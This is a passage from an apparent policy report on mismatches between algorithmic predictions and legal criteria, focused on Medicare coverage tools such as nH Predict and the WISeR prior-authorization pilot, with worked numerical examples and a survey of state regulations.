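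Coston and colleagues also criticise the format of many checklists. Yes-or-no questions discourage discussion, and asking whether a team has completed every step before release implies that the release will go ahead. Canada has required its government agencies to complete algorithmic impact assessments since 2019. They expect that a thorough assessment would have to deal with validity, but a form can't ensure that unless it includes questions about validity.

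Any of these forms would work better if it also included the provision that governs the decision, written out condition by condition, and the blinded review's error rates for flagged and unflagged cases. Someone filling in the form can easily write that a proxy is "appropriate", but would find that answer much harder to defend if the same form showed that one proposed denial in five was wrong.

### What silent running cannot reveal

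*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent evaluation of a British tool, in which radiologists did not see its results. This removed the risk that they would rely on the tool too much, so the evaluation could not measure that risk. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the related point that a silent evaluation cannot directly show that workload or reporting times have fallen.

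How often staff defer to the model could determine how many of the 300 wrong flags become wrong denials. If staff catch 80% of them, 60 patients wrongly lose coverage, compared with 240 if they catch only 20%.

The evidence suggests that people respond to scores in different ways. Wang, Landers and colleagues describe a study in which a model helped pathologists distinguish types of liver cancer when it was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports similar benefits and harms. In a trial that Liu and colleagues cite, however, caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended programmes for job seekers.

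Responses can also depend on whom the case is about. In another study in the bias checklist, judges read descriptions of invented defendants, and some judges also received a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the probability of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% but raised it for poorer defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%. Reviewers could not have predicted this difference from a silent run of the risk tool.

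Before deployment, an insurer can test how much its staff defer to the score by using closed cases, where nobody's coverage is at stake. It gives staff the 60 wrongly flagged charts mixed with others, and shows the score to a random half of the staff. If staff wrongly deny 10% of the 60 without the score and 35% with it, showing the score would raise wrong denials across the 300 wrong flags from 30 to 105.

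The real increase could be larger, because staff may take more care when they know they are being studied, and because no manager in the study judges them by how closely their decisions match the forecast.

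## Choosing what to do about a gap

An organisation that finds a gap between its score and the legal or ethical criterion has five main options, which it can combine. It can train the model on a better label, use the score for fewer purposes, have a person make each decision, replace the forecast with software that applies the written rule, or decide without a prediction.

### Changing the label

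A better label helps most when the criterion concerns a future outcome that someone can record. In the care-management audit, switching the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, with the same data and training method.

The main expense is collecting the new label. The organisation has to collect it for people it turned down as well as people it accepted, or the new label will reflect the old decisions.

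An easier but partial fix is to keep the model and recalibrate its scores against a measure closer to the criterion, collected for a sample. This corrects the estimate attached to each score, but applying the same increasing function to everyone's scores leaves their ranking unchanged. If a model that predicts costs ranks a seriously ill patient low because she rarely sees a doctor, she will still rank low. Recalibrating each group separately can remove average differences in error between groups, but not the errors within each group, and using race this way may break discrimination law.

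Changing the outcome label can't close the gap when the decision depends on what someone is entitled to today. A length-of-stay model retrained on better outcomes would still predict a future outcome rather than determine what the patient is entitled to now.

### Using the score for less

A length-of-stay forecast is well suited to booking home aides and estimating how many beds will be free next month. Both uses depend on when patients leave, which is what the developers trained and tested the model to predict. Limiting the forecast to these uses is hard once everyone can see it. An insurer that wants it only for planning should keep it out of the files that coverage reviewers open, and out of staff targets like the one STAT reported at naviHealth.

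Another way to narrow the use is to let software approve requests but never refuse them. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues recommend something close to this in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026). Their policy brief summarises their January 2026 *Health Affairs* article on *utilization review*, in which insurers decide whether to pay for care a doctor has recommended. In a 2024 survey they cite, 37% of large insurers reported using AI for prior authorization. Insurers approve most of these requests, so Mello and colleagues think the clearly allowable ones suit automation, which would give clinicians more time for the rest. They want the closest scrutiny for tools that could wrongly indicate that a request should be denied.

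In the hypothetical silent run of 10,000 cases, the tool flagged 1,500 patients for denial. Under an approvals-only policy, the insurer would continue coverage for the other 8,500 without review, including about 425 who no longer met the criterion. Clinicians would judge the 1,500 flagged cases from the beginning, and coverage for the 300 patients flagged wrongly would depend on the clinicians' decisions.

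But the clinicians would know that the tool had not approved any of the charts in their queue. Since 80% of those patients fail the criterion, the clinicians would soon expect to deny each case. The insurer could add 1,500 unflagged cases, chosen at random, without telling the clinicians which they were. Only 42.5% of the patients in the queue would then fail, and clinicians would still review 3,000 cases instead of 10,000. The insurer could also use the added cases to keep estimating wrong approvals.

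Software that never refuses anyone can still delay care. Hanson reports an April 2026 survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks under WISeR, Medicare's prior-authorization pilot. Before the pilot, hospitals typically finished the same procedures within about two weeks. If a tool recognises routine cases less often among patients with thin medical records, those patients will wait longer even though people make all the refusals.

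### Requiring a person to decide

Lawmakers and insurers rely on human review more than on any other safeguard. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human review often makes matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight required, so the policies give false assurance, which legitimises flawed tools and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal.

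Some evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault made the tool display some incorrect risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

That finding is evidence against the claim that people always follow scores. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to a mismatch, because those scores were wrong by the tool's own standard. When a tool works as designed but predicts the wrong quantity, its output may look ordinary. A physician has no reason to doubt a 17-day forecast for a patient with a broken hip if most such patients do leave around then. She will discover the problem only by checking the patient's condition against Medicare's rules,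 after which she doesn't need the forecast.

Figures from Texas suggest that human reviewers changed many results. A *Washington Post* analysis, cited in a lawsuit over WISeR and relayed by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), found that 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. If both figures describe the same requests, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 that were not approved at first. They may have approved some of those because doctors sent more paperwork, and the figures don't show how many of the 16 remaining refusals met Medicare's rules.

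Mello and colleagues worry that if software assembles and summarises the evidence, a physician reviewer may start with a fixed idea of the right answer before deciding. Suppose a patient walks well but has an infected wound that needs a nurse every day, and the summary mentions only the walking. Even a physician who reads the summary carefully will refuse her, as the software would have.

One strict proposal would require insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the more complex ones without an AI-curated summary or a recommendation to deny. Its proponents accept that this would save less time.

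A less drastic option is to have the reviewer record a finding on each condition from the chart itself, and see the score only afterwards, if at all. She also needs enough time, and managers who don't judge her by how closely her decisions match the forecast. In its July 2026 letter, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare whether its policy still barred AI from making final denials, and what the company had done to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians. The answer to the second question would be much more informative, because physicians can make every final decision and still sign whatever the software suggests.

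### Software that applies the written rule

A language model could read a patient's chart, compare it with each of Medicare's conditions and quote the passages that support its answer, instead of forecasting a discharge date. The model would then be meant to assess Medicare's criteria directly, but whether it does depends on how its developers trained it.

Suppose they tune the model on reviewers' past decisions. Training then rewards the model for estimating the probability that a reviewer would deny coverage given the chart, so the model learns whatever rule the reviewers actually applied. Putting the text of the regulation in the prompt does not change what the training rewards.

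In this invented example, an insurer has 10,000 past decisions. In 500 of them, the patient had stopped improving but still qualified because she needed skilled therapy to prevent decline. Reviewers wrongly denied 350 of the 500. The developers compare a model that imitates the reviewers with one that applies the rule correctly to these 500 patients:

| | Model that imitates reviewers | Model that applies the rule |
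|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewers on the other 9,500 cases | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Decision on the 500 patients | Denies all | Approves all |
| Agreement with reviewers on the 500 patients | 350 | 150 |
| Total agreement | 93.75% | 91.75% |
| Wrong denials among the 500 patients | 500 | 0 |

If the developers choose the model that agrees most often with past decisions, they will pick the one that imitates the reviewers. That model also treats these patients worse than the reviewers did. If the charts don't show which patients a reviewer would have approved, the model will deny all of them, because denial is the most likely decision for each. The error rate then rises from the reviewers' 70% to 100%. A more capable model would not solve this problem, since it would only imitate the reviewers more closely.

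Mello and colleagues describe the same danger in existing tools, which can treat an insurer's past denials as "true" signals of what was appropriate. They add that a tool for predicting whether an appeal will succeed may learn from the insurer's past behavior. An insurer that rarely reversed its denials on appeal would then appear to have usually been right, which gives it an incentive to keep denying.

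The developers can avoid much of this by testing the software against blinded clinicians' findings and on constructed cases. They should do this even if they never tuned the model on the insurer's decisions, because it may have picked up from its initial training text the idea that coverage ends when a patient stops improving. The software should also give a separate answer for each condition and combine the answers by fixed logic.

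The chart can still be incomplete. Mello and colleagues note that electronic health records often lack information about social support outside clinical settings, which can affect whether care at home is practical. If the record doesn't show whether a patient meets a criterion, the software should request the missing information instead of treating the criterion as unmet. An old chart also can't replace a current examination of the patient.

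There is little published evidence on whether these systems apply coverage rules correctly. Mello and colleagues say that concrete evidence on the effectiveness of AI tools in insurance is scarce and that many insurers do not document their models' accuracy.

### Deciding without a prediction

An insurer can control the length of stays without forecasting them, by reassessing every patient at fixed intervals and paying until a clinician finds that the patient no longer qualifies. The 100 patients in the nH Predict section needed 2,000 days of care in total, and a payment limit set at the median forecast of 17 days removed 535 of those days.

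If clinicians reassess every patient weekly and make no mistakes, no patient loses a day of needed care. The insurer pays for at most 520 days beyond what patients need, which happens if every patient stays until the review that ends their coverage. Reviews every three days lower that maximum to 175 days, or about 9% of the days needed.

More frequent reviews cost more, and each one is another chance for a reviewer to end coverage wrongly. Even so, the comparison shows that an insurer has options besides using the forecast or paying indefinitely.

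Elsewhere, dropping the prediction might mean investigating a random sample of benefit claims, or texting reminders to every defendant instead of only those with high scores. A plain eligibility rule is another possibility, though it may also rest on a poor proxy. These options are most attractive when the prediction is weak or the service is cheap enough to give to everyone.

### What the rules on coverage algorithms regulate

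A legal rule that limits the grounds for a denial can forbid using a model's prediction in place of the criterion. If the rule only specifies who must sign the denial, the mismatch remains when that person relies on the same score.

CMS's February 2024 guidance does the latter. It bars plans from ending care because of a length-of-stay forecast alone, and from using an algorithm that determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, her physician's recommendations or clinical notes. Under the guidance, a plan with its own published criteria should use software only to apply them faithfully. CMS adds that these criteria are static, so a plan can't use AI to change them over time. A plan could easily do that unintentionally by regularly retraining a model on its latest denials.

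The guidance also restates the rule that when a patient appeals the end of her coverage, the plan must show that ending it was correct. A forecast that similar patients usually leave by day 17 would not show that.

The regulation behind the guidance is still in force, and *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, a survey published in May 2026 by the health policy organisation KFF, treats both as current. The Trump administration did not finalise further rules proposed in 2024 on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI. The main weakness is enforcement. According to Mello and colleagues, the federal rules don't require plans to have a process for ensuring they meet the standards.

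California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* describes it as barring insurers from denying medically necessary care based solely on an algorithm and requiring review by a licensed human. The statute also requires a tool to base its determination on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and not solely on a group dataset. An insurer covered by the Act could not defend a denial only by pointing to how long similar patients usually stay.

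The Act also requires insurers to review their tools periodically and revise them to maximise accuracy and reliability. It does not specify which outcome to measure accuracy against, so an insurer might check a discharge model only against discharge dates.

Other states have passed narrower or different requirements. KFF's survey covers laws enacted by 28 April 2026:

| Requirement | Example | Does it deal with the mismatch? |
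|---|---|---|
| A clinician must make the denial | Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary | Only if the clinician checks the criterion independently |
| The tool must use the patient's own clinical circumstances | Alabama | Yes, at least in part |
| The insurer must disclose its use of AI | Utah | No, but it tells patients what to ask about |
| Regulators may inspect the tool | Texas, at any time | It could, if inspectors ask what the tool predicts |
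| The tool must not discriminate | Washington | Only where the mismatch affects groups unequally |

KFF found the second kind of requirement in only "a couple" of states. Separately, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which lets regulators request evidence of how an insurer validated a tool. Since March 2026, the association has been piloting an evaluation tool for insurers' AI systems in 12 states. How useful the evaluation tool is here will depend on whether regulators compare the label with the coverage rule.

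These protections also leave out many patients. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance law. Federal standards displaced most of the state-law claims in the nH Predict case, so a Medicare Advantage patient in California may get little help from SB 1120. The administration has urged Congress to override many state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge some of them in court.

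### WISeR in traditional Medicare

CMS's rules for the WISeR pilot let a company refuse a request only after a clinician confirms that the request fails Medicare's coverage criteria. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician, according to CMS's description of how it pays the companies.

The payment terms can reward a company for wrongly refusing requests. CMS ties payment to scores for timely and accurate decisions, but records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) show that a low score reduces a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company earns $200 for each refused request that Medicare never pays, and correctly refuses 1,000 requests, earning $200,000. If it also wrongly refuses 300 and doctors get 60 of those reversed, it earns $248,000. A 10% penalty reduces that to $223,200, still $23,200 more than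 without the mistakes. In this example, the penalty would have to be about 19% to remove the gain.

CMS has other sanctions. It threatened to withhold payments from the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, over missed deadlines, and a company could also lose its contract. But a payment scheme that rewards wrong refusals needs either good audits or much larger penalties.

EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These totals don't show how many refusals were wrong, since CMS chose services it considered prone to waste. Innovaccer, by contrast, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. That was a sensible default for patients, though it left requests unscreened in the meantime.

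In the study that Levin-Scherz summarises, prior authorization probably caused the fall in the targeted procedures, since services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change. The effect weakened between the first and second quarters.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the companies' tools apply Medicare's criteria or predict past decisions. According to EFF, little is known about how the algorithms work or what data their developers trained them on.

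The pilot was still running in early December 2026, but its future was uncertain. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the document launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a repeal. Hanson explains that the stopgap law funding the pilot expires on 11 December, and that opponents may try to cut off the money in the next spending bill. In its planning documents, CMS also considered expanding prior authorization to more urgent services, including cancer treatment.

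### Whether an imperfect score can beat human judgment

Human decisions rest on poor proxies too. Long before anyone blamed an algorithm, Medicare reviewers were refusing care to patients who had stopped improving. A model is at least easy to examine, because an auditor can run it on thousands of cases and see what changes its score. If the model makes fewer serious mistakes than people do, insisting on human judgment could harm the people it is supposed to protect.

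The best-known evidence for this argument comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court. They could not observe this outcome for defendants whom judges had jailed. But judges received cases more or less at random, so the researchers could start with the defendants lenient judges had released and let the model choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges.

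In simulations, the model could reduce missed court appearances by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to about 42% without increasing missed appearances.

"Better" here mainly means fewer missed appearances. That was a reasonable measure because New York law told judges to consider the risk of flight and not future danger. But the label is the same for a defendant who fled and one who forgot the date. Judges may also have considered things it leaves out, such as whether a defendant would lose her job or who would look after her children. The researchers addressed part of this objection by checking other outcomes, including arrests for violent crime. They found that the model could improve on those too without widening racial disparities. This makes it harder to attribute the gains to judges' efforts to prevent other crimes, but it doesn't show that the model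 would do better on an aim that nobody recorded.

The result also came from a simulation, and real judges can override a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. This supports Green's doubts about human oversight, but the study again measured performance by recorded misconduct before trial. A judge who released a defendant so that he would not lose his home might be counted as having made a mistake.

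In a fair comparison for Medicare coverage, clinicians would check decisions made by the tool and by people against the coverage rules, without knowing who or what made each decision. The federal review of insurers' refusals in June 2019 found that 13.3% of the refused requests met the rules, which gives a rough human baseline. If a tool proposed the same number of refusals from the same requests, and clinicians found that only 8% of the requests it refused met the rules, that would be strong evidence in the tool's favour. If the tool only predicted departure dates better than people do, that would not be evidence about which of them should decide coverage.

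Even at 8%, 80 of every 1,000 refusals by the tool would be wrong, and the insurer would still have to consider each patient's own circumstances. Abiri (2026) argues more broadly in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance does not give anyone the right to decide. An insurer could instead use the tool to check refusals made by people and send the doubtful ones to a second clinician, so that the tool's mistakes could not take away anyone's care.

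### Matching the remedy to the gap

One system can have several gaps, and fixing one may leave the others. The table starts with criteria that do not call for a forecast, because an organisation should rule out that problem before spending money on better labels. The last row covers decision dependency.

| Gap | What to try first | What may still go wrong | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|---|
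| Not a forecast, as with Medicare coverage or proof of fraud | Keep the forecast for planning, and have someone apply the rule to the person's own facts | Reviewers may follow the score or apply the wrong rule | Reassess at fixed intervals, with no score |
| A different quality, as when inaccurate claims stand in for fraud | Collect a closer label, including for a random sample of people the old system ignored | The new label may also favour some groups | Use the score only for what it does measure, such as likely overpayments |
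| Poor recording, as when re-arrest stands in for offending | Improve the records, or correct for error rates measured separately in each group | Some errors will remain unmeasured | Don't use the score to justify severe decisions |
| Wrong time horizon, as with five-year survival after a liver transplant | Retrain with a window that fits the aim, and check who changes places | Longer forecasts are less certain | Publish the window's effect, and let those responsible for the policy decide whether it is acceptable |
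| Merged aims, as when missed hearings stand in for flight | Train separate models, and have policymakers decide how much each aim counts | Rare outcomes are hard to predict | Offer help that suits most people, such as reminders, and don't treat the score as a measure of flight |
| Past decisions changed the recorded outcomes | Estimate what would happen without the intervention | Unrecorded reasons for past decisions can bias the estimate | Run a randomised trial where that is ethical, or limit the forecast to planning under current practice |
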